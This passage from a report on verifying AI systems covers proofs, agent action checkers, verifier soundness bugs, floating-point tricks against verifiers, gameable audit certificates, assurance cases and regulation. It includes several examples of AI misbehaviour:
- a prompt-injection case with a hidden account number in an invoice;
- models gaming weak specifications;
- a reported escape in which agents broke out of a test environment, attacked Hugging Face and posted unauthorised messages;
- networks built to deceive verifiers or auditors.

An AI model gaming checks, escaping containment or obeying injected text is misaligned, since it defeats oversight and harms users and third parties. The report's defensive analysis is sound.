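Another approach is to check what the model produces rather than the model itself. If a model writes a program and a proof that the program meets a specification, a proof checker can accept or reject the proof even if the model is unreliable.

Anthropic and the formal-methods company Theorem have shown that this can work on a large scale. They used Claude to prove security properties of 123 open-source libraries from OSS-Fuzz, a Google project that searches for bugs by running software on automatically generated inputs. The proofs apply to the compiled code that a processor runs, and they total 180 million lines, or about 1.5 million per library (Smith, *Claude Writes 180 Million Lines of Proofs*, 2026). In *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026), Anthropic compares this work with the verification of the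 seL4 operating system kernel, which took 20 person-years.

The properties proved are narrow. In one example from Anthropic, the proofs show that single-threaded test programs built from a library cannot crash with a memory error on any input up to a set size. The proofs apply to versions compiled for RISC-V chips, so they don't automatically cover the same library on another processor. They also don't show that the library calculates the right results, or that other programs use it safely. In some cases Claude had to fix bugs before it could complete the proof.

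A model that writes both the program and the proof can also exploit a weak specification. If a sorting program's specification requires only that the output be in increasing order, a program that always returns an empty list satisfies it. The specification must also require the output to contain the same items as the input. Someone therefore has to read the specification carefully, particularly if the model that wrote the code is prone to cheating.

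### Enforcing formats and rules on tools

A developer can also guarantee the form of a model's answers. Before the model chooses each token, a separate program removes every token that would break the required format. Suppose a lending system must answer "approve", "refuse" or "refer", and the model assigns them probabilities of 50%, 20% and 0%, with the other 30% on "unsure". The program removes "unsure" and rescales the rest, so "approve" has a probability of 71% and "refuse" 29%.

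This guarantee holds for every prompt, including hostile ones, as long as the program has no bugs and no length limit cuts the answer off. The answer may still be wrong. In this example, the format also forces a guess when the model is uncertain, so it should include an option such as "unsure".

For agents, the most useful guarantees concern actions. As with the runtime guard described earlier, a small program checks each action before the agent carries it out. To control where information goes, it can label every piece of data as trusted or untrusted:

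1. Data from the user or an approved list starts as trusted, and data from emails, web pages and documents starts as untrusted.
2. Anything calculated from untrusted data is also untrusted, including a summary of a web page.
3. The payment tool accepts an account number only if it is trusted.

Suppose a user asks an agent to pay an invoice, and hidden text in the invoice gives an attacker's account number. The number is untrusted, so the checker refuses the payment whatever the model does. To prove that this always works, the developer shows that no single operation can turn untrusted data into trusted data or bypass the payment rule. The property then holds however many steps the agent takes. The checker is ordinary software with written rules, so established verification methods apply to it.

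The rules still allow some attacks. Hidden text might cause the agent to pay the wrong supplier from the approved list, and the payment would go through because that supplier's account number is trusted. A stricter system fixes the sequence of actions before the agent reads any outside text. The text can then affect values, such as the amount of an invoice, but not which actions the agent takes. The amount may still be false, so the system also needs a limit on it. The stricter system can't handle a request such as "do whatever this email asks" without going back to the user.

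Safeguards tend to make agents less useful. Multi-CaMeL protects agents that pass work to one another. EconoTimes' *Multi-CaMeL Records 0% Attack Success in AI Agent Benchmark* (2026) reports that no attacks succeeded against it on one benchmark, though this doesn't prove that none can. On another benchmark, the agents' task completion rate was on average 3.2 percentage points lower than with safeguards on each agent separately.

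A proof about a checker also assumes that every action passes through it. In July 2026, OpenAI agents escaped from an offline test environment and attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The agents had no permission to communicate, but about 1,200 of them posted over 70,000 messages on a shared message board, according to Faisal. Rules for approved tools would not have covered those messages. The developer has to show that the agent cannot bypass the checker, by checking the network connections, passwords and software that the agent can reach.

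## Checking the verifier and its proof

A developer can confirm a counterexample by running the model on it, but a "proved" result usually leaves nothing to run. A false "proved" is also the more dangerous mistake, since it can put a faulty model into use. It can happen because the verifier has a bug, because the deployed model calculates slightly different numbers from the mathematical network in the proof, or because the guarantee depends on something outside the proof, such as a well-chosen specification or trustworthy test data.

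### Bugs in leading verifiers

False proofs are hard to notice because, as Kaulen and colleagues point out, the true answers to most competition problems are unknown. If one tool returns "proved" and no other tool finds a counterexample, the result usually stands. In 2023 the verifier Marabou "proved" every property in a set of vision-transformer problems, but these proofs later turned out to be unsound.

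Zhou, Shen and colleagues (2024), in *SoundnessBench*, got around this by building networks with errors that they had planted themselves:

1. Choose random inputs and labels. For half of the inputs, also choose a point almost ε away that the network must get wrong.
2. Train the network to get each planted point wrong, but only by a small margin, since a large one would make the error easy to find.
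3. At the same time, run PGD around every input and train the network to resist the last 300 changes that PGD found.
4. Attack the finished network much harder, with 1,000 restarts of 5,000 steps and with AutoAttack, and discard any planted error that these attacks find.

This left 206 hidden counterexamples in 26 small networks. In one network with 25 inputs and ε = 0.5, the planted points were on average 0.00026 from a correctly classified point. If the misclassified region around a planted point extended only that far in every direction, it would fill about 10⁻⁸² of the ε-ball, so random testing would never find it.

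α,β-CROWN and NeuralSAT both "proved" robustness for all ten inputs with planted errors in two of the networks. The fault was in a library that both tools use to calculate bounds. These networks have average-pooling layers, which slide a window over a picture and average the values inside it. The library assumed that the window always moves by its own width, and it gave wrong bounds without any warning when the step was different. Its developers have since fixed this. The 2023 version of Marabou gave false proofs for 29 of 30 planted errors in three other networks, possibly because of a fault in how it worked with an outside solver.

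PyRAT and the 2024 version of Marabou gave no false proofs, but this is limited evidence that they are sound. On most of the networks, they rarely reached a verdict within 100 seconds, and a run that times out can't reveal a bug.

### Problems with a known answer

In *Stress-Testing Neural Network Verifiers with Provably Robust Instances*, Troxell, Alexandr and colleagues (2026) built 225 problems in which the network is robust. One design uses pairs of units such as ReLU(s + 1) − ReLU(s). A person can easily prove that this difference is never negative, because a ReLU never falls when its input rises. But if s lies between −2 and 2 and a verifier bounds each unit separately, it gets 0 to 3 for the first and 0 to 2 for the second. Its lower bound on the difference is therefore −2, which makes the property hard for it to prove.

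Marabou wrongly returned "not robust" for five of the problems, NeuralSAT for two and nnenum for one. α,β-CROWN and PyRAT made no such mistakes. Most of the mistakes came from numerical tolerances, for instance when ε was 99.9% of the distance to the nearest real counterexample. Troxell and colleagues describe all 225 answers as proved, but they checked the last condition for 22 of the networks with a numerical search from 50 random starting points, which could miss a violation.

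They also made some problems in which the network was not robust, and these exposed a more serious bug in a popular verifier, which the paper does not name. A verifier has to rule out every wrong category, but one of this tool's preliminary steps could return only the result for the last category it checked. For example, if the network could output the third category by mistake but not the last, the tool returned "proved". Its developers have fixed this bug too.

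*The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* reports that eight of the 13 tools gave at least one wrong answer or claimed a violation without a valid counterexample, although the penalty for a wrong answer was 15 times the reward for a right one. The newcomer Agate made these errors 955 times, partly because of a last-minute bug in the code that writes counterexamples. NeuralSAT made them 94 times and α,β-CROWN once. The totals don't separate false proofs from missing counterexamples, so they don't show how often each tool gave a false proof.

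A verifier can also give wrong results without a programming mistake, because the optimisation solvers inside many exact verifiers round their numbers. In 2021 Zombori and colleagues built a network that exploits this rounding. Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity (2025) tested several verifiers on it in *No Soundness in the Real World*. MIPVerify, MN-BaB and RefinePoly, which use such solvers, gave wrong results, but DeepPoly and the 64-bit version of β-CROWN, which rely on bound propagation, did not.

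### Replaying, repeating and planting

The quickest check is to run every counterexample on the deployed model, which takes a fraction of a second. This would have exposed the false "not robust" verdicts, but it cannot check a proof. The 2026 competition checked counterexamples this way, using a fixed version of the program that runs the networks. The input had to meet the precondition exactly. If the output missed the forbidden range by no more than 0.0001, the tool that submitted the counterexample kept its points, but its answer could not count against a tool that had returned "proved". Earlier editions had allowed a tolerance on the conditions, so two contradictory answers could both be correct.

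The developer can check a proof by running a second verifier. This at least doubles the computing, and the second tool may not finish. In the competition's regular track, α,β-CROWN proved 1,982 properties and PyRAT proved 1,586, so PyRAT could have confirmed at most 80% of α,β-CROWN's proofs. The two tools should also share as little code as possible. NeuralSAT would have confirmed α,β-CROWN's false proofs because both tools relied on the same faulty library.

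A developer whose network contains an unusual kind of layer can also train a small network with that kind of layer and plant errors in it, as Zhou and colleagues did. If the verifier "proves" the small network robust, its proofs about the developer's network can't be trusted either.

### Proofs that a small program can check

A better solution is for the verifier to write down its proof so that a much simpler program can check it. For example, the verifier proved that the earlier network's output, y = 2.5 − h₁ − h₂, is positive by splitting the problem into three cases. In the case where both units are active, h₁ + h₂ equals 2x₁, so a counterexample with y ≤ 0 would need 2x₁ ≥ 2.5. But x₁ ≤ 1, and multiplying by 2 gives 2x₁ ≤ 2, which contradicts 2x₁ ≥ 2.5.

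The proof certificate for this case is just the multiplier, 2. The checker multiplies the conditions by the numbers in the certificate, adds them up, and confirms that the result is impossible. It does the same for the other cases and confirms that together they cover every allowed input. The check doesn't depend on how the verifier chose the cases or found the multipliers, and the checker can use exact fractions to avoid rounding. A bug or rounding error in the verifier could then make a certificate fail the check, but it couldn't make a false proof pass.

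Certificates can be very large. A proof with a million cases and a thousand multipliers per case contains a billion numbers, or about 8 gigabytes. Arithmetic with exact fractions is also much slower than a GPU's rounded arithmetic. The checker must also interpret the network correctly, and one that misinterpreted average pooling in the same way would have accepted the false proofs. Zhou and colleagues say that each existing proof-producing method works only with a particular verifier. The competition's organisers describe requiring certificates as a long-term goal, so most developers can't yet rely on certificates.

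### When the product calculates something else

Even a correct proof may not hold for the deployed network, because most verifiers model the network with exact arithmetic, while the deployed program rounds its results. Double precision, a common 64-bit format, can represent every whole number up to 2⁵³ (about 9 quadrillion) exactly, but 2⁵³ + 1 gets rounded to 2⁵³. A computer working from left to right therefore gets 0 for 2⁵³ + 1 − 2⁵³ but 1 for 2⁵³ − 2⁵³ + 1.

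A network adds up thousands of products in an order that depends on the processor, the software library and the number of inputs the network handles at once. On a GPU the order can change between runs. The result also depends on the number format. In single precision the same problem starts at 2²⁴, so 2²⁴ + 1 − 2²⁴ is 0, while in double precision it is 1.

Szász and colleagues turned this into an attack by adding to a digit classifier a unit that detects the computing environment from such a sum. In most environments the network works normally and gets 98.11% of test digits right. When the unit detects its target environment, accuracy drops to 0.11%. One version scored 0.11% on a GPU when it received pictures one at a time and 98.11% on the same setup when it received ten at a time.

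The researchers then ran eight verifiers on these networks. A verifier passed if it did not report the network as robust on any of 100 test images.

| What triggers the wrong answers | Environments in which accuracy fell to 0.11% | Verifiers that passed |
|---|---|---|
| A different number format from the verifier's | All with that format | 0 of 8 |
| Order of addition, easy version | 5 of 8 | 8 of 8 |
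| Order of addition, harder version | 1 of 8 | 4 of 8 |
| Order of addition, hardest version | 0 of 8 | 0 of 8 |

The hardest version adds 512 ones, then 2⁵³, then −2⁵³, for an exact total of 512. A verifier that adds from left to right also gets 512, and its bounds allow no other value. But a computer that starts with 2⁵³ loses all the ones to rounding and gets 0, which triggers the wrong answers. None of the eight environments added the numbers in such an order. Szász and colleagues argue that a verifier should catch the fault anyway, because no one can list every order that a complex system might use.

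These networks were built to deceive, and an ordinary network would not normally add 1 to 9 quadrillion. By a standard result, the rounding error of a sum in any order is at most roughly the number of terms, times the combined size of the terms, times the error of a single rounding. For 1,000 terms whose sizes add up to 100, this limit is about 0.006 in single precision, and the actual error is usually far smaller. Later layers can enlarge the error, but rounding is unlikely to matter if a verifier proves that the right category leads by at least 0.5, though it might if the proven lead is 0.0001. Szász and colleagues cite a 2025 study that created adversarial examples just by changing the order of operations, so inputs very close to a decision boundary are at risk even in ordinary networks.

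The attack is a bigger concern for someone who buys a model than for someone who trained it. A buyer can look for enormous weights, but a supplier could avoid them by building up the large number over several layers.

A more common problem is that developers compress a network after testing it. If they round 1,000 weights to the nearest 0.01 and every input is 1, a weighted sum can change by as much as 5. The compressed network is a different function, so it needs its own proof.

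### Making the arithmetic match

Developers can keep the computing environment constant by using one number format, one order of addition, and specific versions of the hardware and software. Szász and colleagues prove, for simple sums, that interval bounds contain the program's actual output if the verifier uses the same order and rounding as the program. Fixing the order slows the program down, because libraries normally use whichever order is fastest. Any update to a driver or library may also require a new proof.

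Fixed-point arithmetic removes the dependence on the order of addition. It stores every number as a whole multiple of a small step, so with a step of 0.001 the number 0.5 is stored as 500. Adding whole numbers gives the same total in any order, provided no total becomes too large to store. Multiplication still introduces rounding errors, but they have a known limit that a verifier can account for. The developer has to convert the model and test it again, and the converted model may be less accurate.

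The verifier can also widen its limits at every sum by the largest possible rounding error. For the hardest network above, the formula gives an error of about 1,000, so the verifier would have to allow any total between about −500 and 1,500. This range includes 0, so the trick would no longer work. In an ordinary network the allowance is small, but it builds up over many layers, and the verifier will then be unable to prove some true properties.

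### Certificates that depend on known data

A lender can use cryptography to show that its model is fair without revealing the model. The lender first publishes a commitment, a code that reveals nothing about the model but would expose any later attempt to replace it. It then gives the auditor a zero-knowledge proof, which shows that the committed model passes a test on the auditor's data and reveals nothing else. Customers can later get similar proofs that the same model made the decisions about them.

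*Certified in Theory, Broken in Practice* (Luck, Franzese-McLaughlin and colleagues, 2026) shows how to get around such certificates without breaking the cryptography. A provider that sees the audit data before committing to a model can forge training data so that a model honestly trained on it does well on the audit and badly elsewhere. In one experiment, a model passed an audit with over 99% accuracy but scored under 30% on new data from the same source. A lender could use the same method to treat the people in the audit data fairly and everyone else unfairly. A standard statistical test comparing the training data with the audit data did not detect the forgery.

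Luck and colleagues reviewed nine published schemes and judged six to be at least partly vulnerable. For three of the six, the verdict depends on details that the original papers leave out, although those papers suggest using public datasets. Of the four schemes that certify fairness, two are vulnerable, and the other two resist the attack and keep checking the model while it is in use.

To prevent this, the provider must commit to the model before the auditor draws the audit data, which must be independent of the model and its training data. The auditor can't safely reuse data that the provider has learned about, so each audit needs a new sample. For fairness, that sample has to be large. In the earlier example of approval rates for men and women, a sample of 20,000 people still left a margin of error of about 1.4 percentage points.

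A formal proof of individual fairness avoids this problem because it uses no sample. Proven bounds on group fairness measures depend on a description of the population, which the auditor should supply, since a lender could make its model look fair by misstating who applies.

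## Deciding whether the evidence is enough to deploy

Each check described so far supports one narrow claim, but the developer must decide whether to release the model. Engineers in aviation, rail and nuclear power make such decisions using an assurance case, a written argument that a system is good enough for a stated use. If the argument concerns safety, they usually call it a safety case. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (2026) reviews how developers build these cases for AI from claims, arguments and evidence.

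The top claim of an assurance case states what must be true of the system in use. The sub-claims below it together imply the top claim, and each has its own evidence, such as a test result or a proof. The case also lists the assumptions that nobody has shown to be true.

### A case for a skin-lesion classifier

Suppose five hospitals want a model to decide which photographs of skin lesions a dermatologist should see. The top claim is that the model misses at most 10% of malignant lesions at every hospital and for every skin tone, without sending too many harmless lesions to the dermatologist. The numbers below are invented. The third column gives the highest rate compatible with the evidence at 95% confidence.

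| Sub-claim | Evidence | Upper limit | Remaining assumption |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misses at most 10% overall | Missed 60 of 1,000 | 7% | Future patients resemble those in the test |
| Misses at most 10% at each hospital | Missed 8 of 150 at the worst held-out hospital | 9% | The hospitals keep their present cameras |
| Misses at most 15% if photographs change slightly | Correct and certified by smoothing for 880 of 1,000 | 14% | Real changes are within the certified radius |
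| Misses at most 10% for each skin tone | Missed 2 of 20 for the darkest skin | 28% | Biopsies are equally reliable for everyone |
| Refers at most 25% of harmless lesions | Referred 200 of 1,000 | 22% | As for the first sub-claim |
| Staff will notice if misses increase | A plan to re-examine some cleared patients | None yet | Reviewers find the cancers that the model missed |

The sub-claim about skin tone is the weakest. The measured miss rate is exactly 10%, but 20 lesions are too few to show much. Even if the model had missed none of them, the upper limit on the miss rate would have been 14%. With 200 malignant lesions and 12 misses, the upper limit would fall just below 10%, so the developer needs about ten times as much data from these patients. Until then, the developer can narrow the top claim and have a dermatologist look at every photograph of the darkest skin, which is safe but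 may make those patients wait longer.

All the evidence must come from the version that the hospitals will use. Since the certificate in the third row applies to the smoothed classifier, the developer must measure the other error rates on that classifier too. Each of the five limits has up to a 5% chance of being too low, so the chance that at least one is too low could be as high as 25%. Using 99% confidence for each would lower that maximum to 5%, but would require more data.

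An assurance case can also become a formality. A British Nimrod patrol aircraft had a safety case when it caught fire over Afghanistan in 2006, killing 14 people. Charles Haddon-Cave's official review in 2009 found that the people involved had widely assumed the Nimrod was safe anyway. A developer should therefore ask someone with no stake in the release to look for reasons why each sub-claim might be false.

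### Choosing the checks

The right checks depend on what a failure would cost, how large the model is, and whether the evaluator has its weights.

| Stakes and model | With the weights | With only the answers |
|---|---|---|
| Low stakes, any model | Test score, subgroup error rates, monitoring | The same |
| High stakes, small model with few inputs | Exact verification, plus closed-loop analysis if it steers a machine or a fairness proof if it judges people | Random tests with a bound on the failure rate; a request that the supplier run a verifier |
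| High stakes, large image model | Held-out sites, subgroup error rates, AutoAttack, randomised smoothing | Held-out sites, subgroup error rates, attacks that use only answers, randomised smoothing |
| High stakes, language model or agent | Sampled prompts, skilled human attackers, rules on every tool | The same |

Smoothing appears in both columns because it uses only the model's outputs, so a buyer can add it to a purchased model. The radius will probably be small, though, if the supplier did not train the model on noisy pictures.

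The order of the checks also matters. Bensalem and colleagues run a verifier only after a search for failures has found none, since there is no point in trying to prove a property that an attack can refute in seconds.

### When a proof is worth its cost

Zhang's two extremes, aircraft and product recommendations, don't settle how much evidence is enough for most uses. *Position: Formal Methods are the Principled Foundation of Safe AI*, a 2025 conference paper, argues that proofs give stronger grounds for trust than intuition, benchmarks or searches for bugs. *Formal Methods for Frontier AI Systems*, a 2026 keynote at the programming languages conference PLDI, extends the argument to chatbots and agents. It presents methods for certifying, for example, that a model writes secure code.

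Proof can also take less work than testing. Suppose a component must fail on no more than one input in a million. By the rule of three, showing this takes three million labelled tests without a failure. If an expert needs a minute to label each one, that is 50,000 hours of work, which the developer has to repeat for each new version. For a small network with a few well-defined inputs, a verifier may finish in minutes or hours. However, the proof covers only the stated property, while the labelled tests check whether each answer is right.

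Critics argue that provable properties are too narrow to matter much. *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety*, an essay on an AI safety forum, argues that no one will obtain strong guarantees about how AI systems behave in the physical world, and that at best there will be guarantees about rough approximations of that behaviour over short periods. A researcher whose proposals the essay criticises replied that engineers should design systems whose safety can be verified, much as chip designers follow rules that keep their designs simple enough to analyse.

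The evidence from closed-loop verification supports both sides. The tools prove properties of equations over a fixed period, often a few seconds, which is about what the essay predicts. But a runtime guard with a proven backup controller is designed for verification, and it works even if no one can verify the network inside it.

*Beliefs about formal methods and AI safety* identifies a different limit, which is that a proof can show that a program meets its specification but not that the specification matches the world. The collision-avoidance networks, for example, satisfied a proven property about head-on intruders and still steered aircraft into near collisions. Even the talk *Formal Verification is Overrated* calls verification an important part of the portfolio and objects mainly to exaggerated claims for it. The dispute is therefore more about how much safety proving narrow properties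 adds than about whether to prove them.

For their systematic review, *Formal methods for safety-critical machine learning* (2026), Newcomb and Ochoa searched four digital libraries for work published between 2020 and June 2025 and selected 46 studies from 916 results. They sorted the studies into eight families of methods, including reachability analysis, constraint solving, integer programming and runtime monitoring. The most common subject was networks that control machines, followed by learned decision policies and perception. Only one study concerned chatbots, and it checked whether a conversation followed a set protocol, not whether the answers were right.

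The review found that most of the studies used small or medium-sized networks. Many tested their methods only on small benchmarks from one field and never in real conditions. Nearly all applied formal methods after training, so the results did not help to train a better model. The methods also require considerable expertise, and few of the studies discussed how to fit them into the software that developers already use. Only seven of the 46 studies explicitly discussed their limitations, and another six did so in part.

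These findings support the critics, but the review probably understates what verifiers can do. It searched four libraries, IEEE Xplore, ACM, ScienceDirect and Springer, which do not carry the recent proceedings of the main machine learning conferences, where much of the work on fast verifiers appears. It also excluded papers that never use the words "formal verification" or "formal methods". These omissions are less likely to explain the lack of trials in real conditions, because the verification competition also runs on benchmarks.

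AI may change how much work formal verification takes. *From Formal Methods to Fuzzing and Back* (2026) reports that leading models became much better at formal proof in late 2025, and that this makes careful review of specifications more important. *AI with Authority, from Application to Silicon* (2026) describes one specialist who used a group of AI agents to build verified systems quickly, and who found verification essential to working at that speed. The specialist does not claim that others would get the same result.

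These savings mostly apply to ordinary code, where the main obstacle was the labour of writing proofs. Neural network verifiers already run automatically, but they are limited by the number of cases they have to check. A language model can help write a better verifier, as one did with Vibecheck, but it can't remove the exponential worst case. Making proofs easier to write will probably help more with the software around a model than with the model itself. *AI Security Priorities* (2026) ranks formal verification of security properties ninth in importance on its agenda, and predicts that it will secure many vulnerable components without eliminating all risks.

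### What authorities ask for

Aviation has the most detailed guidance on learned components. Conventional software standards rely partly on measuring how much of the code the tests exercise. *Finding Common Ground for Airborne Machine Learning Certification* (Bezzecchi, Fabre and Cofer) points out that a single test can exercise every unit of a network, so 100% coverage is no evidence that the network was tested thoroughly.

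EASA, the European aviation agency, therefore asks for "learning assurance", which is evidence about the data, the training and the finished model. Its guidance includes objectives for numerical bounds on how well the model generalises and for robustness to small changes and unusual conditions. If the developer changes the hardware or software that runs the model, an analysis must identify which objectives to reassess. Bezzecchi and colleagues report that EASA will at first accept only models trained by supervised learning, with training finished before they enter service. It will not yet accept them in components at the two highest assurance levels, where failures could be catastrophic or hazardous and proof is most needed.

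In November 2025 EASA proposed detailed specifications for trustworthy AI in aviation, and in June 2026 it published a proposed third issue of its guidance. Both were still proposals in September, according to a paper EASA (2026) wrote for a conference of Asian and Pacific aviation authorities. The paper also says that a tool may not need formal approval if someone fully and independently checks its output. By that reasoning, a verifier that writes certificates for a separate checker would need less scrutiny than one whose verdicts people accept without checking.

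In the United States, the FAA has started with individual products instead. It agreed with Collins Aerospace on what evidence would be acceptable for a small network that suggests cruising altitudes. Collins chose this function because the pilot makes the decision, so a failure would have minor consequences.

The industry standard for learned components, called ED-324 in Europe and ARP6983 in the United States, comes from a joint committee that began in 2019. SAE International and EUROCAE's *ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025) gave a target publication date of June 2026, but EUROCAE's *Annual Report 2025* (2026), released that month, still listed the standard as under development.

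The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) publishes recommendations for medical devices that are not legally binding. In its January 2025 draft guidance on AI-enabled devices, which covers the whole life of a product, the FDA asks manufacturers to describe their training and test data, report performance for relevant subgroups and explain how they will monitor the device. Under separate guidance finalised in December 2024, a manufacturer can submit a plan that lists the intended changes to a model, the tests that each change must pass and the risks involved. If the FDA authorises the plan, the manufacturer can make those changes without a new application.

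The EU AI Act is binding law, and its strictest duties apply to "high-risk" systems, which include many medical devices as well as models that screen job applicants or assess people's creditworthiness. Article 15 requires an appropriate level of accuracy and robustness throughout the system's life. The provider must state the accuracy in the instructions for use and, where appropriate, protect the system against adversarial examples. Article 10 requires providers to examine their data for biases that could harm people's health, safety or fundamental rights, and to take measures against them. The Act sets no numerical thresholds for these requirements, so providers have to justify their own.

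The EU AI Act entered into force on 1 August 2024 and applies in stages. Under the original text, duties for high-risk uses such as hiring and lending were to start on 2 August 2026, and those for AI in regulated products such as medical devices on 2 August 2027. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing these dates to December 2027 and August 2028 at the latest, so providers should check the current consolidated text. EASA is writing specifications for aviation that correspond to the Act's requirements.

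None of these documents makes formal proof a general condition of approval. Bezzecchi and colleagues describe formal methods as one of several techniques "being explored" to satisfy EASA. EASA and Collins conclude in their joint report that these methods can help meet some key objectives, but they recommend no particular method or tool. A proof can therefore strengthen an application, but the developer has to explain to the authority what the proof covers.

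### Why a human reviewer is not enough

EASA warns that putting a human "in the loop" is not enough, since people may trust the system too much or too little. Too much trust can take the form of automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's answer even when there is evidence against it. This weakens an argument developers often make, that a model's errors matter less because a person makes the final decision.

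Dratsch and colleagues measured this in *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023). They asked 27 radiologists to rate 50 mammograms on a standard scale of cancer risk, with suggestions that supposedly came from an AI system. In fact, the researchers had chosen the suggestions. The first ten were correct, but 12 of the other 40 were wrong.

| Radiologists | Correct when the suggestion was correct | Correct when the suggestion was wrong |
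|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 80% | 20% |
| Moderately experienced | 81% | 25% |
| Very experienced | 82% | 46% |

Suppose the lesion classifier misses six of every 100 malignant lesions and a doctor looks at every photograph. If the doctor noticed 80% of the errors, about one cancer would remain undetected. If the doctor noticed only 20%, as the inexperienced radiologists did, about five would remain. Judging lesions is a different task from the radiologists', so the doctor could notice a larger or smaller share of the errors, but an assurance case should not assume that reviewers judge independently of the model.

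The hospital can measure the effect by slipping photographs paired with answers known to be wrong into the reviewers' work. It can also ask doctors to record their own judgement before they see the model's answer. This takes more time, which reduces one of the main benefits of using a model.

### After release

The assumptions in an assurance case can stop being true at any time, for example when a hospital buys a new camera. The hospital should log each input, the model's version and answer, and the final human decision. Without the version number, no one can tell whether an update caused a failure.

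A hospital can spot some warning signs without correct labels. If the share of patients that the model refers jumps from 24% to 40% in a week, the patients, the cameras or the software have probably changed. Detectors of unfamiliar inputs can also reveal such changes. But neither method measures how many cancers the model misses, and the hospital may never find out, because doctors normally biopsy only referred patients.

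The plan in the last row of the table addresses this by having dermatologists re-examine a random sample of cleared patients. Suppose the five hospitals photograph 2,000 patients a month, of whom 100 have a malignant lesion. The model clears about 1,500 patients, including six of those 100, so about 0.4% of the cleared patients have cancer. If dermatologists re-examine 100 cleared patients a month, they will find two or three missed cancers in six months.

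The developer needs to set a stopping threshold before release, when there is less pressure to keep the system running. A reasonable rule might be to stop if the reviews find six or more missed cancers in six months. If the model is working as expected, this rule has about a 4% chance of stopping it by mistake. If the number of misses has doubled, the rule has only about a one-in-three chance of detecting the change in that time. With 500 reviews a month and a threshold of 19 misses, the chance of a false alarm stays about the same, but the chance of detecting a doubling rises to over 80%. The sixth sub-claim is therefore weak unless the hospitals pay for many more reviews.

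Some failures, such as the model giving the same answer to every photograph, should lead the hospital to stop using the system at once, whatever the statistics show. The hospital also needs a fallback, such as sending all photographs to a dermatologist, and enough staff to use it.

After every update, the developer has to repeat the tests, attacks and proofs. Newcomb and Ochoa describe a safe way to do part of this, which comes from a 2023 study of vehicles that receive updates over the air. Several retrained models run alongside the active one, and a monitor checks them all against the same formal safety properties. The vehicle switches to a new model only after that model has turned out to be safer or more robust than the active one. A hospital could do the same with the lesion classifier by running the new version for a few months without showing anyone its answers.
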